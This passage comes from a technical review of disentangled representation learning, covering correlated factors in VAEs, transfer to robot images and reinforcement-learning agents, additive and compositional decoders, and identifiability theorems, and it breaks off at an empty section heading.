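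An entangled code can reach the higher figure. For example, the first latent could switch between large red and small blue objects, taking each value half the time. The second could mark exceptions, one picture in ten, where the colour is the opposite of the usual one for the object's size. Exceptions are equally common among large and small objects, so the two latents are independent, as the model requires, and the decoder can reproduce the table exactly. But changing the first latent changes both size and colour.

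The gap of 0.37 also appears in the part of the KL term that measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from the prior. If size and colour have separate latents that fully determine them, those latents are correlated, and this part can't fall below 0.37. Raising β gives this part more weight, so the pressure towards independent latents, which was meant to favour disentanglement, now works against it.

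Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a version of this for continuous factors. They assume that the prior's latents are independent, that the true factors are not, and that a smooth, reversible map can turn the factors' distribution into the prior. They also assume a decoder that draws the right picture for every set of factor values. The model's average log-probability then falls short of the best possible by

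$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c)),$$

where $p^*(c)$ is the true distribution of the factors and $p_\theta(c)$ is the one the model implies. A disentangled code transforms each factor separately, so the factors in $p_\theta(c)$ come out independent. They are not independent in $p^*(c)$, so the divergence is above zero. When the true factors are independent, as in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, disentangled and entangled models fit the data equally well. With correlated factors, the disentangled model fits worse.

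An entangled code fits better, which might be a reason to accept it, but it becomes misleading when the two factors stop varying together, as in the thermostat example.

### Correlation in trained models

To see how much this matters in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. With both factors of that pair measured on a scale from 0 to 1, they drew the values $a$ and $b$ with a probability proportional to

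$$e^{-(a-b)^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

A small σ confines the data to a narrow band in which the two factors rise together. The 2,880 models trained without supervision cover the same six VAE variants that Locatello and colleagues used, each with six regularisation strengths and five random seeds.

Their main score measures how hard it is to separate two factors in the code. They linked each latent to the factors it helps to predict, removed the links from weakest to strongest, and recorded the point at which the two factors no longer shared a latent. A higher score means more entanglement.

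| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 (strongest) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On 3D Shapes, the median score of the other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09, so the entanglement was specific to the correlated pair. The effect was much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, where the other pairs had medians of about 0.13 and 0.16. Joshi and colleagues found that correlated data alone can lower a disentanglement score, which might explain part of the trend. But the decoded pictures confirm that the mixing is real. In strongly correlated models from 3D Shapes, one latent typically moved size and angle together along the main line of the correlation, and a second produced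 small departures from that line, much like the two latents in the example above.

The usual overall scores, including DCI, showed no clear trend with correlation, because they average over all factors and one bad pair hardly changes the average. The problem was visible in DCI when Träuble and colleagues computed it on the correlated pair alone. They also measured unfairness, meaning how much a prediction of one factor depends on another that should not influence it, such as a person's sex. Unfairness rose with the correlation.

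The entangled codes still had some use outside the training distribution. The model with the best DCI score under the strongest correlation could reconstruct pictures whose combination of size and angle had practically zero probability in training, and the codes of these pictures extended the grid formed by the training pictures. This result is better than the failures on missing pairs in the previous section, but it comes from a few selected models, and neither factor was shape.

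Träuble and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the entanglement. The first adjusts a trained model and needs labels for the two correlated factors. They found the two latents that mattered most for these factors, fitted a linear regression from the latents to the factors, and replaced the latents with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, the entanglement score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 under the next strongest. Using 10,000 labels improved the scores little further.

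Linear regression suits factors with a natural order, which colour lacks. With a small neural network and 1,000 labels, the score for object colour and size fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle fell only from 0.25 to 0.20.

The second repair, training on pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor, worked better. The method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't require a label for the factor that changed. It estimates which latents stayed the same and gives both pictures a shared value for them. The resulting models often had perfect DCI scores, whatever the strength of the correlation. The pairs followed the same correlation, so if size changed while the angle stayed fixed, it usually changed only a little. These small changes were enough to separate the factors, though this required a dataset in which all the other factors could be held exactly fixed.

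### New to the predictor or new to the encoder

Robot images naturally contain correlated factors. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) uses pictures of a robot finger with three joints and a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. Some combinations never occur because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. The dataset has one million simulated pictures, which cover about 0.065% of the possible combinations, and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

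Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated pictures with eight cube colours. The small networks common in earlier work failed to capture all the factors, so the team built an encoder with 23 convolutional layers. Half the models learned from single pictures and half from pairs that differed in one factor. Only the models trained on pairs learned highly disentangled codes, and 29% of those models had DCI scores above 0.99.

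Dittadi and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained a second model, the predictor, to predict the factors from the encoder's code. This let them distinguish two kinds of shift. If the encoder was trained on blue cubes but the predictor only on red ones, a blue cube is new only to the predictor. A cube in a colour outside the original eight is new to both. In each test, they measured the error on all the factors except colour.

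| Change at test time | New to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Colours from the encoder's eight that the predictor has not seen | No | Strong for decision trees, mild for neural networks |
| Colours outside the eight | Yes | Weaker, but still noticeable for decision trees |
| Photographs of the real robot | Yes | Minor at best |

The disentanglement score was therefore a good guide to performance only when the encoder was given data like its training data. The first row is easy to explain for decision trees, which split the data on one latent at a time. If all the training cubes are red and colour has its own latent, that latent hardly varies, so splitting on it does not help a tree predict position. A blue cube then changes a latent that the tree does not use. In an entangled code, the blue cube also shifts the latents that the tree uses to predict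 position. A neural network can combine latents and undo some of the mixing, so it benefits less from a disentangled code, and only very high disentanglement seemed to help the networks.

This reasoning depends on the encoder mapping the new picture to the right latent values. If the encoder has never seen a yellow cube, yellow may also change the latents for position, however well these were separated on the training colours. Montero and colleagues found the same weakness in their encoders, which mapped unseen combinations onto familiar ones.

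Dittadi and colleagues trained half their models on pictures with two kinds of added noise: fine grain on single pixels, and broad light and dark patches that resemble uneven lighting. These models had significantly lower errors on new colours and real photographs, where disentanglement had not helped. The noise made no difference when the encoder had already been trained on pictures like those in the test. On real photographs, the average error for the cube's position was below 5% of its range along each axis, although the encoders had been trained only on simulated images. Other factors were much harder to predict.

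*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which introduced MPI3D, had earlier found less transfer from simulation to reality. Models learned from simulated images transferred poorly to real ones, but the simulations were useful for choosing a model and its settings. Locatello and colleagues had found that such choices barely carried over from one image set to another. The results may differ because the simulations in MPI3D show the same robot arm and objects as the photographs.

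### Agents that act on a code

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested whether disentanglement helps when a code is used to move a robot, which is harder than reading a cube's position from the code. They trained 240 encoders, half of them with pairs, on the simulated robot pictures and then froze them. On top of these encoders they trained 11,520 policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Each policy was a network that chose the finger's movements from the code and the joint readings. The two tasks were reaching the cube and pushing it to a target.

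The policies were trained with the cube in four of the eight colours used to train the encoder. At test time, the cube appeared in one of the other four colours or in a colour that was also new to the encoder, or it was replaced by a sphere. On the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with reward when the colour was new only to the policy, but there was no correlation when it was also new to the encoder.

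Differences in how informative the encoders were might explain even the weak correlation. The more disentangled encoders also tended to be more informative, meaning that a small neural network could predict the factors more accurately from their codes. Träuble and colleagues therefore estimated each policy's expected success from its encoder's informativeness, and found that the remaining differences in success were unrelated to disentanglement. This was still true when they added a penalty that encouraged the policy to rely on fewer inputs, which should favour codes with separate factors, although the penalty improved generalisation overall.

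A different measurement did predict how well the policies would generalise. Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to read the factors from the code and measured its error under a similar shift, such as new cube colours. Encoders with lower error led to better policies. They used this test to pick 50 policies and ran them on the real robot with green and blue cubes. About 80% placed the finger within 5 cm of the cube, without any training on real images. Adding noise during encoder training helped here too.

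Many policies generalised well however disentangled their encoders were. When a sphere in the training colours replaced the cube, every policy came within 5 cm of it on average, though the encoders had been trained only on cubes. This is a weaker test than having a decoder draw the sphere, because reaching for an object requires its position but not its shape. Training on larger and more varied image collections doesn't guarantee robust agents. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most pretrained encoders did no better under such shifts than encoders learned from scratch.

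### Does disentanglement cause the gain?

Both robot studies train many models and test whether those with higher disentanglement scores also perform better later. Such a correlation is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't establish that disentanglement caused the better performance, because the models also differed in supervision, noise, β and random seed. In the study by Dittadi and colleagues, only models trained on pairs scored high, so every high-scoring model also had extra information in training. The pairs may have improved the code in ways unrelated to separate latents.

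The adjustment by Träuble and colleagues removes one alternative explanation, but it could also hide a real benefit. If separate latents make the factors easier for a small network to extract, and this makes the policy more robust, then informativeness is part of how disentanglement helps, and adjusting for it would make disentanglement look useless. A more direct experiment would take one disentangled code, rotate its latents as in the 45-degree example, and train new policies on both versions. Both codes would contain the same information, so any difference in performance would be due to how that information is arranged.

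### From synthetic pictures to photographs

The photographs in the robot studies showed the same scene as the simulations. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, tested transfer between less similar datasets. They trained encoders on synthetic images with known factors, using pairs of images that differed in one factor, and applied the encoders to other images. They then fine-tuned each model on the new images for 50,000 steps without factor labels. Each result is an average over 20 models.

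Dapueto and colleagues looked for three properties that correspond closely to the parts of DCI: explicitness to informativeness, modularity to disentanglement, and compactness to completeness. To test compactness, they compared the accuracy of a classifier given only the latent most strongly tied to a factor with that of a classifier given the whole code.

They chose this latent with a new score called OMES, which uses pairs of pictures that differ in only one factor, such as size. If a latent doesn't encode size, its values for the two pictures should agree, so their correlation across many pairs will be close to 1. If it does, the correlation will be lower. One minus the absolute correlation therefore indicates how strongly the latent encodes the factor. OMES compares the grid of these numbers with an ideal one in which each latent matches exactly one factor. Unlike DCI, it doesn't depend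 on the choice of regressor.

Even a simple change of appearance caused large losses in accuracy. Models trained on plain dSprites identified the horizontal position, one of 32 values, in 76.3% of pictures when the shapes were coloured, but in only 17.8% when the background was filled with noise. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the noisy pictures to 45.7%.

The first set of real images was based on Coil-100, photographs of 100 objects on a turntable against a black background. Dapueto and colleagues added rotations in the picture plane and changes of size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for encoders trained on coloured dSprites:

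| Factor | Whole code | Whole code, fine-tuned | Best latent | Best latent, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 23.3 | 44.2 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| Rotation in the picture plane | 34.6 | 47.8 | 11.5 | 13.4 |
| Size | 38.6 | 46.2 | 33.2 | 30.0 |
| Turntable angle | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Size transferred well to a single latent, probably because it means much the same thing in both datasets. The turntable angle didn't transfer at all, because the flat shapes used for training contain nothing like a turn in depth. Accuracy for the angle was no better than the 1.4% expected from guessing among its 72 values. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the accuracy for the object, but only when the classifier could use all the latents, so the new information was spread over several of them. Training on 3D Shapes instead didn't help with the turntable angle, because the viewpoints in 3D Shapes vary in a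 much simpler way.

The second real set showed household objects from 51 categories, with cluttered backgrounds, occlusion and unlabelled changes in lighting. A classifier using the whole code identified the category in 86.4% of pictures before fine-tuning and 88.9% after. The task was fairly easy because each category contained a single object, which the classifier only had to recognise in other views. With the best single latent, accuracy was 36.7% before fine-tuning and 38.3% after. The DCI disentanglement score was only 0.078 and fell to 0.055 with fine-tuning.

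Dapueto and colleagues conclude that explicitness is usually preserved in transfer to real images, while modularity and compactness decline. They also write that fine-tuning is never harmful, but it lowered the DCI score on household objects, and accuracy for position fell by about five percentage points when they fine-tuned dSprites models on the coloured version. Their main comparisons include no deliberately entangled encoder, so it is unclear how much of the successful transfer was due to disentanglement.

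Training on photographs instead of synthetic images brought no improvement. Encoders trained on the Coil images and applied to the household objects averaged 48.3% over all factors with the whole code, compared with 50.1% for those trained on coloured dSprites. Similarity between the factors of the two datasets seems to matter more than whether the source images are real. Dapueto and colleagues therefore suggest designing synthetic data around the factors of interest, though they don't yet have a way to measure how similar two datasets are. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* reports a more favourable result for cell microscopy, but there the unwanted change in appearance was one of the factors to separate, whereas the household photographs varied in background and lighting in ways the synthetic training images did not.

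## Decoders that can render new combinations

The decoder that Montero and colleagues trained on true factor values still failed on missing pairs. Because the images contained shapes as complicated as hearts, it was hard to see what the decoder did instead of combining shape and position. Liang and colleagues used a simpler task, in which a network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and has to draw a Gaussian bump (a single soft-edged spot) at that point of a small grey image. There is no encoder, so every error comes from the decoder.

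The training images had no bumps in a large square in the middle. Every $x$ and every $y$ still occurred in training, because bumps to the left and right of the square share its $y$ values and bumps above and below it share its $x$ values. In another version, the missing square was in a corner. The network received the coordinates in one of several forms. In the simplest, one input unit becomes more active as $x$ increases and another as $y$ increases. In a richer form, each coordinate has its own row of 28 units, and activity in the row peaks at the correct value. Separate units always carry $x$ and $y$, so the input is fully disentangled.

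None of the networks learned to draw bumps throughout the missing square. Some drew correct bumps just inside its border, where the inputs overlapped with training inputs. Further in, they drew several bumps at once. Convolutional and fully connected networks gave similar results.

### Superposed training images

The extra bumps shared a coordinate with the target. For a target at (14, 14), the output might contain bumps at (14, 5) and (5, 14), positions that did occur in training. Liang and colleagues could approximate such outputs by adding two of the network's output images, one for the correct $x$ and the average training input for $y$, and the other for the correct $y$ and the average training input for $x$.

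They tested this explanation with a kernel, which here is a function that gives the similarity between the network's outputs for two pairs of coordinates. Let $\kappa_x$ be 1 if the two pairs have the same $x$ and 0 otherwise, and define $\kappa_y$ in the same way. If the network draws correct bumps, two images should match only when both coordinates match, so their similarity should be $\kappa_x\kappa_y$ (ignoring the overlap between neighbouring bumps). If it superposes training bumps that share either coordinate with the target, the similarity should be

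$$\kappa_x + \kappa_y - \kappa_x\kappa_y,$$

which is 1 when at least one coordinate matches. Liang and colleagues compared images generated for the missing square with images generated for training positions, and the overlap between their pixels followed this "either coordinate" pattern. The network therefore responds to $x$ and $y$ separately, but it responds by adding up whole bumps from its training data.

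To find out where the coordinates get mixed, they measured how the activity of each layer changes when $x$ or $y$ changes slightly. Call these changes $J_x$ and $J_y$, each a list with one number per unit. The score for a layer is

$$1 - \frac{|J_x \cdot J_y|}{|J_x|^2 + |J_y|^2}.$$

The score is 1 when the two changes are perpendicular and falls to its minimum, 0.5, when they are identical. Both the score and the accuracy of linear probes for $x$ and $y$ declined from layer to layer. The layers also stretched the plane of positions unevenly, especially in the missing square. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the hole in the training data. The input coordinates form a simple plane, but the training images form a surface with a hole, so the layers have to bend the plane into that surface.

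This bending may not be the whole cause, because superposition also appeared without it. In another experiment, a network learned to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the 4s at 160 and 200 degrees, although its internal representations stayed smooth, with little distortion. The task also had only one factor, so there were no separate factors to become re-entangled.

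### Stripes as building blocks

A Gaussian bump is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe. If $s$ is the width of the bump, the brightness of the pixel at $(u, v)$ is

$$e^{-\frac{(u-x)^2 + (v-y)^2}{2s^2}} = e^{-\frac{(u-x)^2}{2s^2}} \cdot e^{-\frac{(v-y)^2}{2s^2}}.$$

The two terms on the right are stripes, the first depending only on $x$ and the second only on $y$. A network that can draw both stripes has to learn only to keep the part where they cross. Liang and colleagues found two ways to encourage this, one through the architecture and one through the data.

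In the modified architecture, the network learns an image-sized grid of numbers for each value of $x$ and each value of $y$, and later layers combine the grids. This design still failed in the missing region until Liang and colleagues added two penalties. The entropy penalty favours grids made from only a few row and column patterns. The variance penalty keeps those patterns smooth, which makes it harder to store details about individual positions. With both penalties, the grids came to look like stripes, and the network could draw bumps even in a missing corner. The variance penalty alone helped much more than the entropy penalty alone, though it raised the error on familiar positions. Using both gave the lowest error in the missing region. The network without penalties had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones.

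The other remedy leaves the network as it is and adds images of single stripes to the training set, with the unused coordinate set to −1. An image $N$ pixels wide needs only $2N$ stripes, one for each value of each coordinate. After training on stripes alone, the network drew a cross, the sum of the two stripes, at new positions. When the training set also included some bumps from outside the missing corner, the network learned to draw bumps inside it.

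This approach needs far less data. Liang and colleagues counted how many training images the network needed before the peak of its output had the correct coordinates in 90% of cases. With bumps alone, the number grew roughly as $N^3$ for images $N$ pixels wide, so doubling the width required eight times as many. With stripes, the network needed about $7N$ bumps and $2N$ stripes, so doubling the width doubles the total. For images 28 pixels wide, that is about 250 training images. They report these savings only for the stripes, not for the penalties. The method also requires images that show each factor by itself. These are easy to make for the two coordinates of a bump, but any picture of a heart's shape also shows the heart at some position.

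### When known images determine a new one

A small calculation shows when familiar combinations are enough to predict a new one. Let $f(a, b)$ be the brightness of one pixel for two factors $a$ and $b$, and suppose that it is a sum, $f(a,b) = f_1(a) + f_2(b)$. Then

$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0).$$

This holds because $f_1(0)$ and $f_2(0)$ cancel on the right-hand side, leaving $f_1(1) + f_2(1)$. If the brightness is 2 at $(0,0)$, 5 at $(1,0)$ and 3 at $(0,1)$, it must be $5 + 3 - 2 = 6$ at $(1,1)$. The same sum can serve as a baseline for the joint effect of two gene edits.

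Now add a term in which the factors interact:

$$f(a,b) = f_1(a) + f_2(b) + c\,a\,b.$$

The effect of $a$ now depends on $b$, which is the simplest form of concept interaction. Suppose all the training data lie on the two axes, where $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. The new term is zero there whatever the value of $c$, so the three known values are still 2, 5 and 3. But $f(1,1)$ is now $6 + c$, and no amount of data on the axes can determine $c$.

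Data from an open region, where $a$ and $b$ can both vary a little in any direction, do determine $c$. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial a\,\partial b$ measures how quickly the effect of $a$ changes with $b$, and for this function it equals $c$ everywhere. We can calculate it from the corners of a small rectangle with sides $h$ and $k$:

$$f(a+h,\, b+k) - f(a+h,\, b) - f(a,\, b+k) + f(a,b) = c\,h\,k.$$

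Once we know $c$ from any such rectangle, we can calculate $f(1,1)$. But small errors can greatly affect $c$. If $h$ and $k$ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is $0.01c$, so an error of 0.001 there becomes an error of 0.1 in $c$.

This also relies on knowing the form of the interaction. If the extra term could be any function of $a$ and $b$, it might be zero throughout the rectangle and large at $(1,1)$. An ordinary deep decoder has roughly this much freedom. If no training picture has a square on the right, many such decoders fit the training data equally well but draw different things in the missing cell. A guarantee for new combinations therefore requires restricting the decoder as well as having separate latents.

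### Additive decoders

The simplest restriction is to require the image to be a sum. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, studied decoders of the form

$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B),$$

where each $z_B$ is a block of latents, for example the position of one ball, and each $f^{(B)}$ draws an image of its own. They proved that training such a decoder to reconstruct unlabelled images can be enough both to recover the blocks and to render new combinations of them.

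The theorem assumes that the true process is also additive, and that the model has the correct number of latents and reconstructs every training image perfectly. The true and learned decoders must both be smooth and reversible, and so must their separate parts for each block. The true decoder must also be "sufficiently nonlinear" (explained below). The support must contain open regions and be connected, so that one can move from any training combination to any other without leaving it, but it can otherwise have almost any shape. The factors may be correlated, whereas the VAEs in the previous section assume that they are independent.

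The proof is easiest to follow with two objects and one factor for each, $a$ and $b$. Let $s$ and $t$ be the learned latents. Perfect reconstruction means that the learned decoder draws the same images as the true one:

$$\hat f_1(s) + \hat f_2(t) = f_1(a(s,t)) + f_2(b(s,t)).$$

We don't yet know whether $a$ depends on $s$, on $t$ or on both. Take the derivative of both sides with respect to $s$ and then $t$. The left-hand side becomes zero because none of its terms contains both latents. Writing derivatives of $a$ and $b$ as subscripts, we get

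$$0 = f_1''\,a_s a_t + f_1'\,a_{st} + f_2''\,b_s b_t + f_2'\,b_{st}.$$

Each of $f_1'$, $f_1''$, $f_2'$ and $f_2''$ is a list of numbers, one per pixel. Sufficient nonlinearity means that no list is a weighted sum of the others, so the equation can hold only if all four multipliers are zero. In particular, $a_s a_t = 0$, so near any point, $a$ depends on $s$ or $t$ but not both, and likewise for $b$. A connected support prevents the latents from switching roles between regions.

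Each part of the learned decoder therefore produces the same images as one part of the true decoder, apart from a constant image. These constants cancel when we add the parts, so the sum is correct for any combination of block values that each occurred in training, even if they never occurred together. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation, because these combinations form the Cartesian product of the values seen for each block. In this report, we call it compositional generalisation.

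A linear decoder fails the nonlinearity condition because its second derivatives are all zero, so the rotation problem from the first section returns. The theory also covers images that are a known one-to-one function of a sum. The Gaussian bump is one, because the logarithm of its brightness is the sum of one term for $x$ and one for $y$. Given the true coordinates, an additive decoder of log-brightness could therefore fill in the missing square. But additivity would not be enough to learn those coordinates from unlabelled bumps, because coordinates rotated by 45 degrees would also produce an additive log-image. The nonlinearity condition fails here because a round bump gives $f_1''$ and $f_2''$ the same value at every pixel.

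To test the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues trained additive and ordinary decoders on pictures of two coloured balls. In one dataset, the balls moved only up and down, and no training picture had both in the upper half. In another, they moved in two dimensions, and their positions were either independent or dependent. The table shows how well the learned latents matched the true positions, averaged over ten runs, where 100 is a perfect score.

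| | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights, combinations seen in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Heights, both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Two-dimensional positions, independent | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Two-dimensional positions, dependent | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the training pictures very well, but only the additive one could draw both balls in the upper half. The second row measures the latents that the encoder inferred for unseen pictures. The theorem covers only what the decoder draws. Inferring latents for unseen pictures is a separate problem, discussed in the next section.

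### Knowing how the parts combine

When one object hides another, the image is no longer a sum. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow for this by separating how each part looks from how the parts combine:

$$f(z) = C(\varphi_1(z_1), \ldots, \varphi_K(z_K)).$$

Each component function $\varphi_k$ draws one part, such as a coloured shape, on its own canvas, and the composition function $C$ merges the canvases, for example by putting the first shape in front of the second. The model must use the same $C$ as the true process, and during training it receives the true factor values along with the images, so it only has to learn the component functions. This is easier than learning from images alone, so the theorem can allow more complex ways of combining the parts.

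The training data must meet two conditions. Compositional support means that every value a component can take at test time also occurs in training, in some combination. Sufficient support means that the training images reveal enough about each component to reconstruct it. If a red circle is always partly behind a triangle, for example, no amount of data will show what the hidden part looks like. Each pixel of the circle's canvas must be visible in at least one training image with the same circle.

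The proof uses the chain rule. For component $k$,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k} \cdot \frac{\partial \varphi_k}{\partial z_k}.$$

The training images determine the left-hand side, and $C$ is known. With enough images of the same component alongside different components, we can solve for the last term, which describes how the component changes with its factors. Adding up these changes from a starting point gives the whole component function. The proof assumes that the model renders the components correctly at one starting point, though the experiments worked without this information.

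Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on pictures of two objects that each varied in position, shape, size and colour. The compositional model had one network for each object and a fixed rule for placing one object in front of the other. They compared it with a single network with about the same number of parameters. The table gives $R^2$ for the pixels over all combinations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average image.

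| Combinations in training | Model | $R^2$ over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all combinations | Single network | 0.931 |
| Random sample of all combinations | Compositional | 0.957 |
| One shape varies while the other keeps a base setting | Single network | −0.500 |
| One shape varies while the other keeps a base setting | Compositional | 0.951 |
| Both shapes similar, within a broad band | Compositional | 0.945 |
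| Both shapes similar, within a narrow band | Compositional | 0.589 |
| One shape varies at a time, with some positions missing | Compositional | 0.895 |

The single network reached 0.948 on combinations like those in training, so the new combinations caused its score of −0.500. In the narrow band, the two shapes were always so close together that some of the rear shape stayed hidden. This violates sufficient support, and performance dropped sharply, though it varied a lot between runs.

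The conditions are stricter than necessary. Wiedemer and colleagues also tested a model in which each component network outputs transparency as well as colour, as many object-based models do. A fully transparent pixel gives no information about the component's colour there, so no training set can meet the sufficient support condition. The model still generalised to all combinations, with lower error than the original model.

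### Interactions of limited order

The two theorems above either rule out interaction between parts or require its form to be known in advance. Brady and colleagues looked for a weaker restriction that would still guarantee disentanglement and the ability to render new combinations. They assume that interactions are more complex within a concept than between concepts, which they call interaction asymmetry. This fits everyday objects. For example, it is hard to move the front half of a car without also moving the back half, but the whole car can move without changing the street around it.

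They make this precise by counting how many derivatives it takes for the interaction between two slots to disappear. Let $f_l$ be the brightness of pixel $l$, let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be latents from different slots, and let $z_k$ be a latent from any slot.

| $n$ | Condition on every pixel | What it allows between slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\dfrac{\partial f_l}{\partial z_i} \cdot \dfrac{\partial f_l}{\partial z_j} = 0$ | Each pixel responds to at most one slot at a time |
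| 1 | $\dfrac{\partial^2 f_l}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j} = 0$ | Several slots can contribute to a pixel, and their contributions add up |
| 2 | $\dfrac{\partial^3 f_l}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j\,\partial z_k} = 0$ | The image can also contain products of two latents from different slots |

Interaction asymmetry holds for a given $n$ if different slots meet the condition in that row, but no slot can be split into two parts that also meet it. The case $n = 1$ covers the additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues. The case $n = 0$ matches earlier work on objects that each occupy their own pixels.

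The disentanglement theorem applies to $n = 0$, 1 and 2. It requires an invertible model whose slots interact at most at order $n$, and a connected support with open regions. The asymmetry must also hold under any linear change of coordinates within a slot. A further condition, similar to sufficient nonlinearity, prevents interactions from cancelling out.

The proof is by contradiction. If the model split one true concept between two slots, such as the front of the car in one and the back in the other, the two halves would interact in a more complex way than the model allows between its slots. The model then couldn't reproduce the images perfectly, contrary to the assumption that it does.

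For new combinations, Brady and colleagues proved that every function that meets the condition for a given $n$ has the form

$$f(z) = \sum_k f_k(z_{B_k}) + \sum_{\alpha} c_\alpha z^\alpha,$$

where $z_{B_k}$ is the block of latents in slot $k$ and the second sum contains products of at most $n$ latents from different slots. For $n = 0$ and $n = 1$ this sum vanishes and the decoder is additive. For $n = 2$ it contains terms like $c\,a\,b$ in the worked example. The proof also works like the example. The way the image changes with one latent is a polynomial of fixed degree in the latents of the other slots, so its behaviour in a small open region determines it everywhere.

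### The attention penalty

A model could be built to have exactly this form, but Brady and colleagues considered that too restrictive, and the right $n$ is usually unknown. Penalising the high-order derivatives directly would take too much computation for realistic images. They instead used a transformer decoder, in which each pixel attends to the slots with weights that sum to 1. The penalty for a pixel is the sum of the products of its weights for different slots. It is 0 if the pixel attends to only one slot, while if the pixel attends equally to two, the product of their weights is 0.25. The full training loss combines this penalty with the reconstruction error and the KL term of a VAE, which discourages the model from using more latents than it needs.

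The model was tested on Sprites, which contains simple shapes on a black background that rarely overlap, and CLEVR6, which contains rendered scenes where objects cast shadows and reflect each other. The object score measures how well the slot with the most influence on each pixel matches the true object. The separation score measures the extent to which a single slot controls each pixel. Both are percentages averaged over three seeds.

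| Encoder and decoder | Sprites, object | Sprites, separation | CLEVR6, object | CLEVR6, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, spatial broadcast decoder | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformers, no extra terms | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformers, attention penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformers, KL term only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
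| Transformers, both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The KL term accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the attention penalty to it raised separation by two to four percentage points, but using the penalty without the KL term worsened the results on CLEVR6. Brady and colleagues found that training with the KL term can lower the attention penalty even when the penalty is left out of the loss, which may explain why the KL term does so well alone.

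The spatial broadcast decoder had the highest separation score on CLEVR6, but it renders each slot almost independently and failed to reproduce the reflections. The transformer with both terms reproduced them, so a more accurate image can come with a lower separation score.

These experiments measured disentanglement on images like those in training. They didn't test new combinations. For those, the theorem requires the limit on interactions to hold outside the training region too. A penalty computed on training images can't ensure this, and Brady and colleagues leave the problem open.

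### Factors that share pixels

Objects that partly hide or reflect each other can also be identified through the sets of pixels they affect. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by how they act on the observation rather than by how their values are distributed. They propose several criteria for when two factors count as independent in this sense:

- **Type D:** the factors affect entirely different pixels, as in the case $n = 0$ above.
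- **Type M:** the factors may share pixels, but neither set of affected pixels contains the other.
- **Type S:** describing the image's changes in terms of the true factors leaves fewer pixels affected in total than any description that mixes them.
- **Type H$_n$:** the mixed derivatives of order $n$ are zero, which covers additive decoders and a version of interaction asymmetry.

As an example of type S, suppose one factor affects pixels 1 to 4 and another affects pixels 4 to 7. The true description has eight entries, four for each factor. A mixed description might replace the second factor with a combination of both whose effects on pixel 4 cancel. That combination still affects six pixels, so the total rises to ten. With two one-dimensional factors, the true description always has the lowest total if less than half of each factor's pixels are shared.

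For each type, Matthes and colleagues proved that a decoder with the same kind of independence recovers the true factors, up to changes within each factor and the merging or reordering of factors. Each result requires that the true factors can't be split further, and some need more conditions, such as a limit on the number of affected pixels for Type M. The data may be statistically dependent, and in some cases different factor values may produce the same image. The H$_n$ result extends the disentanglement theorem of Brady and colleagues beyond $n = 2$, an extension they had conjectured but not proved.

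Type M allows partial occlusion and reflections, but these theorems are only about recovering the factors and do not guarantee that the decoder will render new combinations correctly. In Type M, if two factors affect the same pixel, its brightness can be any function of both, so the training data may not determine the brightness for a pair of values that it doesn't contain.

Type S is also difficult to use in training because counting affected pixels over all possible descriptions is intractable. Matthes and colleagues instead tried an existing penalty on overlapping effects. The penalty worked when the overlap was small, but training became more likely to get stuck in a poor solution as the overlap grew.

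### Where the guarantees stop

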